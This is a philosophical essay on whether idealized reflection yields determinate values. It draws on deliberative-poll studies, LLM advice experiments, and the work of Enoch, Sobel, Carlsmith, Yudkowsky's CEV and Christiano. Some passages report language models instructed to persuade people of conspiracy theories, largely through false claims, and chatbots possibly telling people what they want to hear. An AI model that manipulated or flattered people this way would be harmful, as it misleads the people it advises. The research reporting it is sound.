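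The delay was short, so a month of thought might have helped. But philosophers who had a stable opinion about the trolley problem had presumably spent much longer on it than the experiment lasted. The order effect also repeated an earlier finding. In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order influenced philosophers' judgments about three kinds of moral case, and which general principles they endorsed afterwards. The effect on principles is more worrying than the effect on single cases, because someone who adopts a principle may apply it elsewhere. Still, both studies measured these effects within one session, so we don't know whether they last. If they do, that would be strong evidence of divergence, since nobody thinks that either order of the trolley cases is the correct one.

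### A weekend of discussion

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a long weekend of political discussion in Dallas. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, which measures what a representative sample of people think about an issue before and after they have had a good opportunity to consider it. Participants received briefing materials with arguments on both sides, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in confidential questionnaires before the event and at the end. A control group of 844 voters who did not take part answered almost the same questions.

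Some changes were very large. Republicans' support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and their support for continuing a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. The control group hardly changed.

Democrats also became more opposed to reducing the number of refugees, but Republicans moved further in the same direction, which narrowed the gap between the parties. The gap narrowed significantly on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply. Average support for expanding oil and gas production also fell in both parties, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

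In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues questioned the participants again ten months later. The table gives their average positions on the 26 divisive proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | At the end | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
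| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the original shift on immigration remained. Almost all of the shift on health care remained, but it was small to begin with. When the researchers compared the participants with the control group over the same ten months, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views.

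This could mean that the participants forgot what they had learned, in which case their views at the end of the weekend are the better guide to what they would endorse on reflection. Or perhaps they got carried away during an unusual weekend and judged more soberly at home. Fishkin and colleagues favour the first view when the aim is to consult the public. They think the judgment that matters is the one people make while the arguments are fresh, and they point out that participants later returned to their usual friends and news sources. This seems reasonable, but it is a decision about when to consult people, which the poll results can't settle. Someone who thinks a reflective judgment should survive ordinary life would choose the later date.

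One difference did last. In October 2020, just over a year after the event, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. We can't attribute the whole difference to the weekend, because the control group had been slightly more conservative from the start and its members were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the control group's initial answers and characteristics to predict how the participants would vote. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those with moderately liberal or centrist views supported Biden more than predicted. The researchers think the event made these people more politically engaged, which fits their finding that participants followed the campaign more closely. So the weekend probably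 had some lasting effect on votes, even though its effect on policy views had faded.

*The Good Council* (Disslbacher et al., 2025), a paper on an Austrian citizens' assembly, says that most studies of public deliberation can't adequately rule out selection bias. For example, people who give up a weekend to discuss politics may be unusually willing to change their minds.

Even with a perfect control group, we would only learn what this kind of discussion does compared with no discussion. There are some hints that other kinds would have different effects. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls gave some people only the information, those people changed their opinions little or not at all. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites studies in which discussion reduced polarization and others in which it increased it, depending on the setting and on who was in the group. If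 Dana's view after a discussion depends on who else took part, we have to specify the other participants as well as the time.

### Reflecting before the discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preparing for a discussion. The researchers assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked questions about their view and was instructed not to push them towards any conclusion. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. In groups of three, participants then discussed one policy by text: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or ending federal funding for public broadcasting.

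After the first seven minutes, 30 percent of those who had talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy on a seven-point scale, as did 23 percent of those who had reflected alone and 17 percent of those who had watched the video, who had been given nothing relevant to think about. People's answers evidently vary a little from one moment to the next, so any study that counts changes of mind will also count some of this variation.

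By the end of the discussion, the average change, ignoring direction, was almost the same in all three groups: 0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 after reflecting alone and 0.79 after the video. The direction of the average change did not differ either. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some changes of mind that the discussion would have produced anyway. This is the best evidence here for a shared shift, because the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random and the groups ended with similar averages.

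Matching averages are weaker evidence about any one person, because two routes could produce the same averages while changing different people's minds. Average support for work requirements and facial recognition fell by about a third of a point, and average support for ending broadcasting funds hardly changed, but individuals moved by about three quarters of a point. Many of them must therefore have moved in opposite directions.

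The discussions also brought the most extreme members of each group closer together, and did so most in the groups that had prepared with the chatbot. Everyone may have found the same arguments convincing, or each group may have moved towards its own middle. In the second case, a person's final view would depend on which two strangers they met. We could test this by comparing people who started with the same opinion and joined different groups.

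Before the discussion, people who had reflected alone held slightly more extreme views than those who had watched the video. Li and colleagues connect this with the theory that people reasoning alone tend to look for arguments for what they already believe. The difference was small and was one of many the researchers examined, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, seven more minutes of thought may strengthen Dana's first reaction instead of testing it.

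### Time and changing values

Time can change what people prefer even if they learn nothing new. Kanwal and Tran describe a common pattern in which people plan well in advance to wait for a larger reward, but take a smaller one when it comes within reach. Dana might likewise endorse lessons starting next month, then endorse the script instead when the first morning arrives.

Values also change over a lifetime, often in similar ways for many people. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to what their peers think, while older people give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. Studies that follow the same people over many years also find systematic changes in personality during adulthood, including greater self-control. But a change that many people share isn't necessarily an improvement. Hunger makes people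 more impatient, for example, and we wouldn't treat Dana's judgments when she is hungry as a better guide to her values. We need some reason to think that age has improved Dana's judgment before we treat her older self's views as more authoritative.

People may also be poor at predicting how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older reported, so 30-year-olds, for example, expected to change less by 40 than 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

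This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared different people and relied on their memories of the past, and the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how much they had changed. But if the illusion is real, it makes it harder for Dana to predict what she would think after a year of reflection. She would probably expect her tastes, including her dislike of programming, to stay much as they are.

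### Advice from AI systems

One question about advice is whether people with different advisers end up with different views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic with the model for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to it about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls, so the researchers could compare the effects of talking to a model with the effects of taking part in a deliberative poll.

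About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls, while conversations about travel showed no such tendency. Because a ten-minute chat is very different from a weekend of discussion, this is some evidence that different kinds of discussion shift views in the same direction. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, although participants rated some of them as much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

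However, the models may not be very independent advisers. Hewitt and colleagues mention earlier research which found that different models tend to have similar political biases.

In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the chats it was practically unchanged. If both results held for the same people, some of them would end up with different views depending on whether they talked to a chatbot or to other voters. We can't be sure of this, because the polls involved different participants and took place several years earlier. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. They measured people's views only immediately after the chat, so their results don't show whether the changes lasted.

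Models instructed to persuade can change people's political views more than the models in this experiment did, which had no such instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that more than a third of the effect on people's views remained a month later.

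Persuasion can also move people in opposite directions. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues instructed a model to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was uncertain about. The model increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it. But when they told it to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at increasing belief. Much of the divergence therefore came from false or misleading claims, which any sensible specification would exclude.

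Conspiracy theories are claims of fact, and accuracy may do less to make advisers agree on questions of value. Thomas's doctor could say only true things and still lead him towards the operation or away from it. Researchers could test this by assigning people to one of two accurate advisers with opposite emphases and asking for their views again some months later. A lasting difference between the groups would be much stronger evidence against a single answer than anything in the conspiracy experiments.

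### Reflecting in dialogue about how an AI should behave

In most of these studies, people rated policies or medical options that someone else had described. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) asked people the more open question of how an AI agent should behave, in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid where other agents had their own orchards. Participants said whether the agent was behaving respectfully and explained why. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others to consider. After this dialogue, which took about 16 minutes on average, they judged 50 new examples.

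Seven of the 21 participants revised their initial feedback after seeing the suggestions. Several said in interviews that their idea of respect had developed during the session, often from simple rules about staying in one's own orchard to more complicated ones. In a second study, nine participants considered which people a self-driving car should protect when it can't avoid hitting someone, and only one revised their feedback. Perhaps these participants started with firmer opinions, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

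Reflection did not lead everyone to the same idea of respect. Participants used 12 different features between them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or collected rubbish before apples, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set. This divergence between people, under roughly the same specification, doesn't count against each person having a determinate view of their own.

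Blair and colleagues also tested whether the dialogues helped a language model predict each participant's later judgments. Including the dialogue raised the model's accuracy from 59 to 68 percent in the first study and from 53 to 65 percent in the second. They conclude that structured reflection helps people communicate what they value. It may, but the dialogue could also have shaped the judgments, because every participant had it before judging the 50 examples. If the model suggests that respect includes clearing up rubbish, and the participant adopts the idea, the transcript will help predict the participant's later judgments. A different suggestion might have led to a different definition of respect and an equally accurate prediction.

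## Is there a reason to choose one idealization over another?

If the language model had suggested something other than clearing up rubbish, a participant might have ended up with a different idea of respect. An experiment could show that the two ideas differ, but we need a reason to prefer one kind of reflection to another to decide which idea to trust.

The usual reason to prefer one condition of an instrument over another is accuracy. A watch with a charged battery is better than one with a flat battery because it is more likely to show the right time. In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch points out that this reason depends on the time being independent of the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be right too, and charging the battery would not make it more accurate.

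Enoch thinks that dispositional and ideal-advisor theories have trouble justifying idealization. If lessons are good for Dana because she wants them, it is unclear what her present wants could be wrong about, or why we should consult better-informed wants instead. People who treat reflection only as evidence don't have this problem. They think something else makes lessons good or bad for Dana, so giving her information can make her wants better evidence of whether lessons are good for her.

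### Enoch's search for a rationale

In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel sets out the four ways to justify idealizing that Enoch considers, then replies to him. One of the four is the comparison with the watch, which fails if responses make things valuable.

Another reason to idealize is that it gives the right results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would be miserable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it even though they would love it. Theories based on actual desires handle both cases badly. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that theories based on idealized desires handle every such case well. But in principle we could construct many theories that match our judgments in every case, so he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour. If we keep adjusting the conditions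 until they give the answers we already accept, we seem to be relying on a standard other than the person's desires.

David Lewis offers a third justification, which appeals to what people already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more once we have. Enoch accepts this, but thinks the best explanation is that we believe, perhaps falsely and without noticing, in facts about value that don't depend on us. Imagining something more fully would then be a way of tracking those facts, as with the watch.

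The last option is to give up that belief and keep the practice. A revisionary theory treats ordinary thinking about value as partly confused and proposes a replacement that preserves as much of it as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument does not undermine this kind of justification. His stated conclusion is only that an idealizing theory probably has to be revisionary to avoid being ad hoc. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

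But the concession doesn't help us choose between Dana's three reflections. People trust judgments they have slept on, talked over with a friend, or lived with for a year. Someone who is free to revise the idea of value could base the revised idea on any of these.

A recent reply to Enoch, Jurjako's *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), has the same limitation. Jurjako defends the view that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if, in conditions where they are rational, they would be disposed to do it because of that fact. He compares reasons to colours. The science of vision gives us some grounds for thinking that colours depend on perceivers, even though they seem to belong to objects whoever is looking, and we could revise our view of reasons in a similar way. Attila Tanyi objects that nothing of great importance changes if colours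 depend on perceivers, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they depend on us. Jurjako doubts this. He also doubts that a revision is necessary, because studies don't clearly show that ordinary people think of reasons as independent of anyone's responses.

On either view, Jurjako thinks idealization is justified because people can be wrong about their reasons. A theory has to distinguish what seems to be a reason from what is one. This is a good argument for idealizing in some way, but almost any idealization would make the distinction. Dana's first impulse could differ from her verdict after ten minutes or from her verdict after a year. Jurjako deliberately leaves the idea of rationality somewhat open and does not assume that all rational people would agree.

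### A clear view of the option

Sobel offers a justification that he thinks Enoch overlooked. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart has a false picture of the marriage, so in a sense she does not want the marriage as it really is. If wanting something makes it good for us, it is natural to require that we want the thing itself, not something we have mistaken for it. Idealizing gives a person an accurate view of the option, including what it would be like to live through. As with the watch, the person has an independent fact to get right, but that fact is about what the marriage would be like, not about its value.

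Sobel compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might ask the taster to cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the taster is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing which flavour will win, and can even run the test double-blind. Arthur Ripstein had argued that we can't choose between possible idealizations without considering the results they give. Sobel thinks the tasting shows that we can, because the aim of an accurate forecast guides the choice.

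Suppose a taster gives chocolate 8 and lemon 7 when each is tasted first, but chocolate 5 and lemon 6 when each is tasted second. Whichever flavour is tasted first wins, chocolate by 8 to 6 or lemon by 7 to 5. But if we want to know which flavour the taster would enjoy more by itself, the lingering taste of the other flavour is a distortion. We should therefore compare only the scores for flavours tasted first, and chocolate wins by 8 to 7. The testers could have adopted this rule before they saw any scores.

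Enoch also argues that actual desires are the natural starting point for these theories, so any departure from them needs a special defence. Railton wanted a person's good to suit that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as they actually are. Sobel answers that a good can suit us before we want it. If you would like butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, the suggestion to try it isn't alien to you, and visitors to a town happily ask locals where to eat. Giving authority to every actual desire would also give it to desires that people disown, such as a smoker's wish for a cigarette.

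One compromise is to count only people's actual desires for things they want for their own sake. On Donald Hubin's version, someone's disappointment on getting a thing may show that they never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replies that Hubin also has to explain why some desires count and others don't. Enoch's answer to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the fact that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

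Sobel seems to be right that we have a reason to prefer some idealizations to others, and his reason helps in Dana's case. If she has never programmed, ten minutes with basic facts probably gives her only a hazy idea of what lessons would be like. His reason also suggests a limit on how much information she needs. Lewis requires full imaginative acquaintance with an option, and Williams requires only the absence of false beliefs. Sobel suggests that they require no more because a person can know what an option would be like without knowing every truth, so Dana can ignore the history of spreadsheets.

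But more than one idealization may provide an accurate view. The two versions of Dana-Plus both know how bored Dana would be in the first lesson and how pleased she would be by the tenth, but one gives more weight to skill and the other to free afternoons. Both see the lessons accurately, so Sobel's reason doesn't settle which of them to follow. This problem hardly arises with ice cream, because enjoying a flavour is part of what it is like to eat it, so a complete forecast more or less includes the verdict. A complete forecast of Dana's life with lessons includes how much she would enjoy it, but not how much her enjoyment should count against other things she cares about.

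In the tasting, the testers make the taster equally hungry for each flavour, but they also have to decide how hungry. Suppose chocolate wins before dinner and lemon wins after it. Both results are accurate, but if we know the taster will eat the ice cream after dinner, we should use the second. We can't always do the same for Dana. If lessons would change what she enjoys and cares about, then what she will be like when she lives with her choice depends on what she chooses.

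Sobel accepts that his justification weakens when nobody could have an accurate view of all the options, for example because living one life spoils a person's experience of another life. We would then have to choose between forecasts that each get something wrong, and decide which errors matter most.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealization in these theories can be. Idealization can be used to give a person a clear view of an option or to decide which of their conflicting concerns should prevail. These are surely different roles, and Sobel has given a reason for only the first.

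### Letting disagreements pick the conditions

Philip Pettit's "A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions" (1999) starts from what people do when their responses differ. Suppose two shoppers disagree about whether a jacket is black or navy. They usually assume that something has affected at least one of their judgments, rather than conclude that the jacket is black for one of them and navy for the other. They take it to the window, and if they now agree that it is navy, they blame the lights in the shop.

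Over many disagreements like this one, people learn to discount judgments made in dim light, under coloured lamps or by someone who is colour-blind. On Pettit's account, the ideal conditions for judging colour are those without the factors that lead people to discount judgments in this practice. Nobody has to list the factors in advance, and people can discover new ones.

Extending this account to value partly answers Enoch. These conditions have their status because they helped settle other disagreements, and nobody chose them to get a particular answer about the jacket or Dana. The account also explains why people so rarely dispute some of them. People discount what they wanted when they were drunk, or when they thought the petrol was gin, because they regularly disown those wants once they are sober or know what is in the glass.

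Dana disagrees with herself, so she would look for something that had distorted one of her three verdicts. She may have rushed during the ten minutes, drifted into new interests during the year, or trusted her adviser too much. If she found she had chosen the script only because she was hurrying to get to lunch, she could discard that verdict. But she might find nothing she regards as a fault in any of the three, and then looking for distortions would give her no reason to prefer one.

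Agreement is also not enough to show that people have removed a distortion. Everyone who reads the novel that turns altruists into egoists agrees afterwards, but altruists who haven't read it need not accept that they are missing anything. Different groups might also settle their disagreements in different ways. One group might discount judgments made in anger, while another thinks people see injustice most clearly when angry. The two groups would arrive at different ideal conditions for judging an insult, though they might still agree about the jacket.

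### Who or what chooses the procedure

*On the limits of idealized values* considers three ways to justify a choice of idealization. We could look for a procedure that is best whatever a person's attitudes are, choose one based on the person's current attitudes, or choose one based on the attitudes they would have after idealization. Carlsmith finds problems with each.

Full information is the leading candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone. It prevents mistakes about means, like that of the man with the petrol, but most people who appeal to idealization want it to do more. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these judgments, and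 no fact about suits or children settles which one.

Giovanni could try to reach a reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting his general principles and his judgments about cases until they fit together. He would have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion that we use the standards that work in subjects with right answers, such as physics. But if simplicity is a virtue in physics because the truth about the physical world is often simple, that is no reason to prefer simple principles when there is no independent truth for them to match.

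Other apparent improvements can hide value judgments in the same way. Denny knows that giving away $10,000 would save several lives, but wants to spend it on a grand piano. If he saw the effect of saving those lives, he would want to donate the money. We might therefore add vivid imagination to his idealization. But what he wants might depend on whether we show him the lives, let him play the piano, or do both, and for how long. Sobel's reason favours doing both, since Denny should have an accurate view of each option, but it doesn't determine how to balance them. Carlsmith similarly asks why we should consult people in a cool hour instead of a hot one. Most of us probably prefer the cool hour, but that preference only shows which one we trust.

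Perhaps the person's own preferences about reflection should decide which idealization to use. If Dana trusts her calm judgments and distrusts salesmen, we imagine her calm and keep salesmen away from her. But people can be as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about anything else. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Someone's preferences about reflection might also depend on the weather, what they had for breakfast, or which books they read first. If we ask which of these situations best represents how they want to work out their values, their answer may depend on the same kinds of things.

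This approach also gives preferences about reflection more authority than a person's other preferences. Suppose Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. An idealized Harriet would normally lack the sadistic desire. But her wish to be rid of it is also a desire, and we need some reason why that desire should win. Sobel notes that Michael Smith made a similar complaint against Humean accounts of reasons. If the stronger desire won, it might be the sadistic one. Most of us would reject that result, but perhaps only because we already think sadism is bad.

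A person can also be mistaken about how to reflect. Carlsmith imagines people who would lock in their beliefs so early that they never discovered their errors, or who would happily look at a pattern of pixels that rewired their values. We want to say that they would not choose these procedures if they knew better. More ordinary doubts often come from a procedure's results. If Dana found that her favourite way of weighing options would make her give up a friendship she cherishes, she might reasonably start to doubt the method, which she could not do if her present preference for it were final.

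If we say that they would choose differently if they knew better, we arrive at the third approach, in which their idealized attitudes determine the procedure. This approach is circular. Dana should reflect in the way she would choose after reflecting properly, but we don't know what reflecting properly is until we know what she would choose.

### When a procedure approves of itself

We could break the circle by requiring a procedure to pass its own test. After Dana goes through it, we ask whether she approves of it as a way of deciding what is good for her. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who can brainwash Dana into caring only about making paperclips can probably also make her remember the brainwashing as the moment she realized what matters. She may also approve of the brainwashing because it gave her the values she now wants to promote.

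Dana's three reflections could all pass this test. After ten minutes, she wants to save time, so she approves of reflecting for only ten minutes. After a year, she cares more about skill and thinks only a long reflection could have taught her to. After talking to her adviser, she trusts the adviser's judgment, including the judgment that advice is valuable. Each version of Dana approves of the reflection that produced her, so the test doesn't help us choose among them.

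Disapproval is more informative than approval. If Dana stayed up all night thinking about lessons and then said that nobody should trust a decision made in that state, we would have some reason to discard her decision, because she would be saying so despite the values she had acquired overnight. Passing the test may therefore be a sensible minimum requirement for a procedure, though brainwashing can also pass it.

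Using another procedure to check each step, such as Carlsmith's extra copies of himself, doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose it takes ten steps to check one step. Checking those ten would take a hundred steps, and checking the hundred would take a thousand. Wherever we stop, the last and largest set of steps goes unchecked. If the result defines what is good for Dana, an uncaught mistake would become part of the definition, and we could call it a mistake only by appealing to a better procedure.

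Another version of the circle affects the idealized person herself. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. Then you should do whatever you would do in your current situation. But you are trying to do what you should, so this doesn't help you decide. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose, instead of trying to conform to what another version of themselves would choose. He doesn't have a full account of how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. A theory based on desires may escape this version of the circle, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them.

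### Extrapolated as we wish

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) tries to let people's own wishes decide how to idealize them. It proposes that a very powerful AI should start by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they agree. The definition also requires our volition to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated".

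Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what someone wants, which can differ from what they decide. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew the diamond was in it. The condition that he thinks faster covers cases where he would find a better way to get what he wants, such as a simpler arrangement of ropes for reaching a banana. The condition that people develop together excludes the views they would form if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell.

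Fred also wants to murder Steve. He says his reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines predicting that this hope would grow stronger over the years, and that Fred, once he hated less, would be horrified that he had wanted to kill. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition.

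This is surely the right result, but we need a reason to reduce Fred's hatred instead of his objection to killing out of hatred. Yudkowsky appeals to Fred's wish to be a better person, but that is one of Fred's present attitudes, and it conflicts with others. Yudkowsky also appeals to how the wish would develop, but the AI already needs some way of extrapolating Fred to predict that.

The requirement to extrapolate Fred as he wishes raises the same problem. We have to ask either the present Fred or an extrapolated Fred how to do it. The present Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and he may have no opinion about extrapolation or a badly mistaken one. If we ask an extrapolated Fred, we first need to know how to extrapolate him. If the answer is "as Fred would wish", we have to ask another extrapolated Fred, and so on.

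Yudkowsky deals with this partly by fixing an order. The AI determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count towards his volition before it works out his extrapolated volition. The programmers also write an initial procedure to start the process, and this procedure can later rewrite or replace itself. But two initial procedures might rewrite themselves in different ways, and the people each one extrapolates might approve of its result. Both could then meet Yudkowsky's requirement that the procedure be consistent under reflection.

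An agent may need only a starting point that leads somewhere good. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost immediately. He thought he had conflated the procedure an AI starts with and what he called a "Nice Place to Live". A starting procedure, like a tie-breaking rule, can be somewhat arbitrary and still serve its purpose.

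Yudkowsky also wants the AI to recognise when an extrapolation is unreliable. He uses "spread" for unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't get one. "Distance" covers both how hard it would be to explain the result to you now and how far the extrapolation departed from firm steps. You would readily agree with a result at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

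Distance and spread should weaken a recommendation to act much more than they weaken a warning against acting. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess.

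These are sensible precautions, but they mostly concern the results of a single procedure. A year of reflection could lead Dana to lessons with almost no spread, almost no muddle and a short distance, while her talk with the adviser led her to the explained script with equally good results on all three measures. The measures would reveal a problem only if the procedure left open which kind of reflection she had. Yudkowsky also chooses in advance to give warnings more weight than recommendations, presumably because he thinks some mistakes are worse than others.

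### Small steps

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more modest approach in a comment on *On the limits of idealized values*. He agrees that we can't define the good as whatever an idealized self would judge good. But he thinks that self's judgment is a useful guide when people are badly placed to work out what is good directly, for instance because they are busy averting a catastrophe. They could trust a slightly improved version of themselves to decide how to improve further. He says we can hope to avoid approving just any procedure that approves of itself "by taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next".

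The approval now comes before the change. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips approves of the process afterwards, but would not have agreed to it beforehand. Dana can agree today to let tomorrow's Dana decide, after a night's sleep and with a record of how often such scripts break. Tomorrow's Dana can then decide whether to try a lesson or talk to someone. Each needs to judge only the next step, and the person she would become is close enough for her to understand.

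A series of such steps can still lead a long way from where it began. Suppose again that w, the weight Dana gives to mastering difficult things, starts at 0.5, and that she approves any step that changes it by at most 0.05. Twenty steps that each raise w by 0.02 would take it to 0.9, and twenty that each lower it by 0.02 would take it to 0.1. She would approve every step in both directions, although either result might dismay the Dana who started at 0.5.

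We could also require the original Dana to approve of where she ends up. Yudkowsky similarly recommends that someone helping a friend should not usually extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree with, and should defer to the friend if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Requiring Dana's approval prevents much of the drift, but it makes her present attitudes decisive, including any mistakes about how to reflect. It also prevents her from reaching conclusions that she could appreciate only after a longer series of steps.

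Christiano expects his suggestion to lose its value quickly, after a few steps have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. People would then face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. He also thinks that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because a person is not a single coherent entity, and different ways of improving her could strengthen some of her conflicting desires and weaken others. The problem is easier to see in a group, where an early reform can change who has the power to decide on the next one. In reply, Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to a self reached by small steps, including about how to continue.

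Dana would probably have no trouble with the first few steps. Sleep and accurate facts would improve almost any decision about the spreadsheet, whichever of her concerns mattered most. After that, she might have to choose between an hour with her adviser and a trial lesson. She could approve of either, but the hour with her adviser might leave her wanting the explained script, while the trial lesson might leave her wanting more lessons.

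## What can be concluded when several idealizations are equally good?

Dana might at first want different things depending on whether she spends an hour with her adviser or takes a trial lesson, but want the same thing in the end. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the hope that, apart from obvious missteps, people would end up in a similar place largely regardless of the order in which they learn and experience things. Carlsmith doesn't claim that they would. Michael Smith, however, once argued that all fully rational people would want the same things. If he was right, we would not have to choose between equally good ways of making Dana fully rational, because they would all lead to the same answer.

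### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational beings would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. If so, the two versions of Dana-Plus, who disagree about lessons, can't both be fully rational.

Smith's claim allows for differences in taste. He prefers beer to wine but doesn't think every rational person must do the same. He treats the preference as part of his circumstances, so he can agree that if he preferred wine, a bar with good wine would give him a reason to go there.

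Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, uses a distinction of Allan Gibbard's to show how much agreement this still requires. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it in any situation where he likes it, so his dislike is a matter of taste. He wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be cruel, so his opposition to cruelty is an ideal. Fully rational people could have different tastes, but they would have to share all their ideals and agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals. The ideals they share would include personal ones that few people see as moral requirements. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in a situation where they have stopped caring about it.

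The two versions of Dana-Plus may disagree in this way. One holds skill as an ideal and wants the actual Dana to become more capable whether or not she cares about it. The other treats caring about skill as a taste that the actual Dana happens to lack. It is hard to see how further reasoning would bring them to agree.

We can find agreement more easily if we describe its object loosely. In Sobel's example, two people might both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they might share only a desire to hear music. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but we can't infer from that what any of them should do. Dana's three reflections all favour some kind of help with the spreadsheet, but the assistant has to give her a particular kind.

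Smith had two main arguments that reasons require convergence. Without it, he thought, people who argue about reasons would be talking about different things, and their reasons would depend on desires they just happen to have. Sobel replies that two people arguing about what Dana has reason to do are both talking about Dana. He also thinks a desire that someone just happens to have can be a good source of reasons. If you like chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, that is enough reason to choose chocolate. On Smith's view, without convergence, you would have no reason even to avoid pain. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* also calls Smith's condition deceptively strong, because it requires unanimity.

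Smith's evidence that rational people would converge is that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended some disputes that once seemed hopeless. But Sobel notes that much of this argument contained errors, relied on religious authority, or was addressed to people who could not object. People who share a moral vocabulary also agree about a lot before they argue. Smith would need cases where facts and logic led people from radically different cultures to agree, and Sobel doubts that there are such cases in history.

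In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that his original argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their moral beliefs as coherent as possible and consider the other's premises carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. To say that one of them started from bad premises, we would already need to know what is desirable, but we were supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners.

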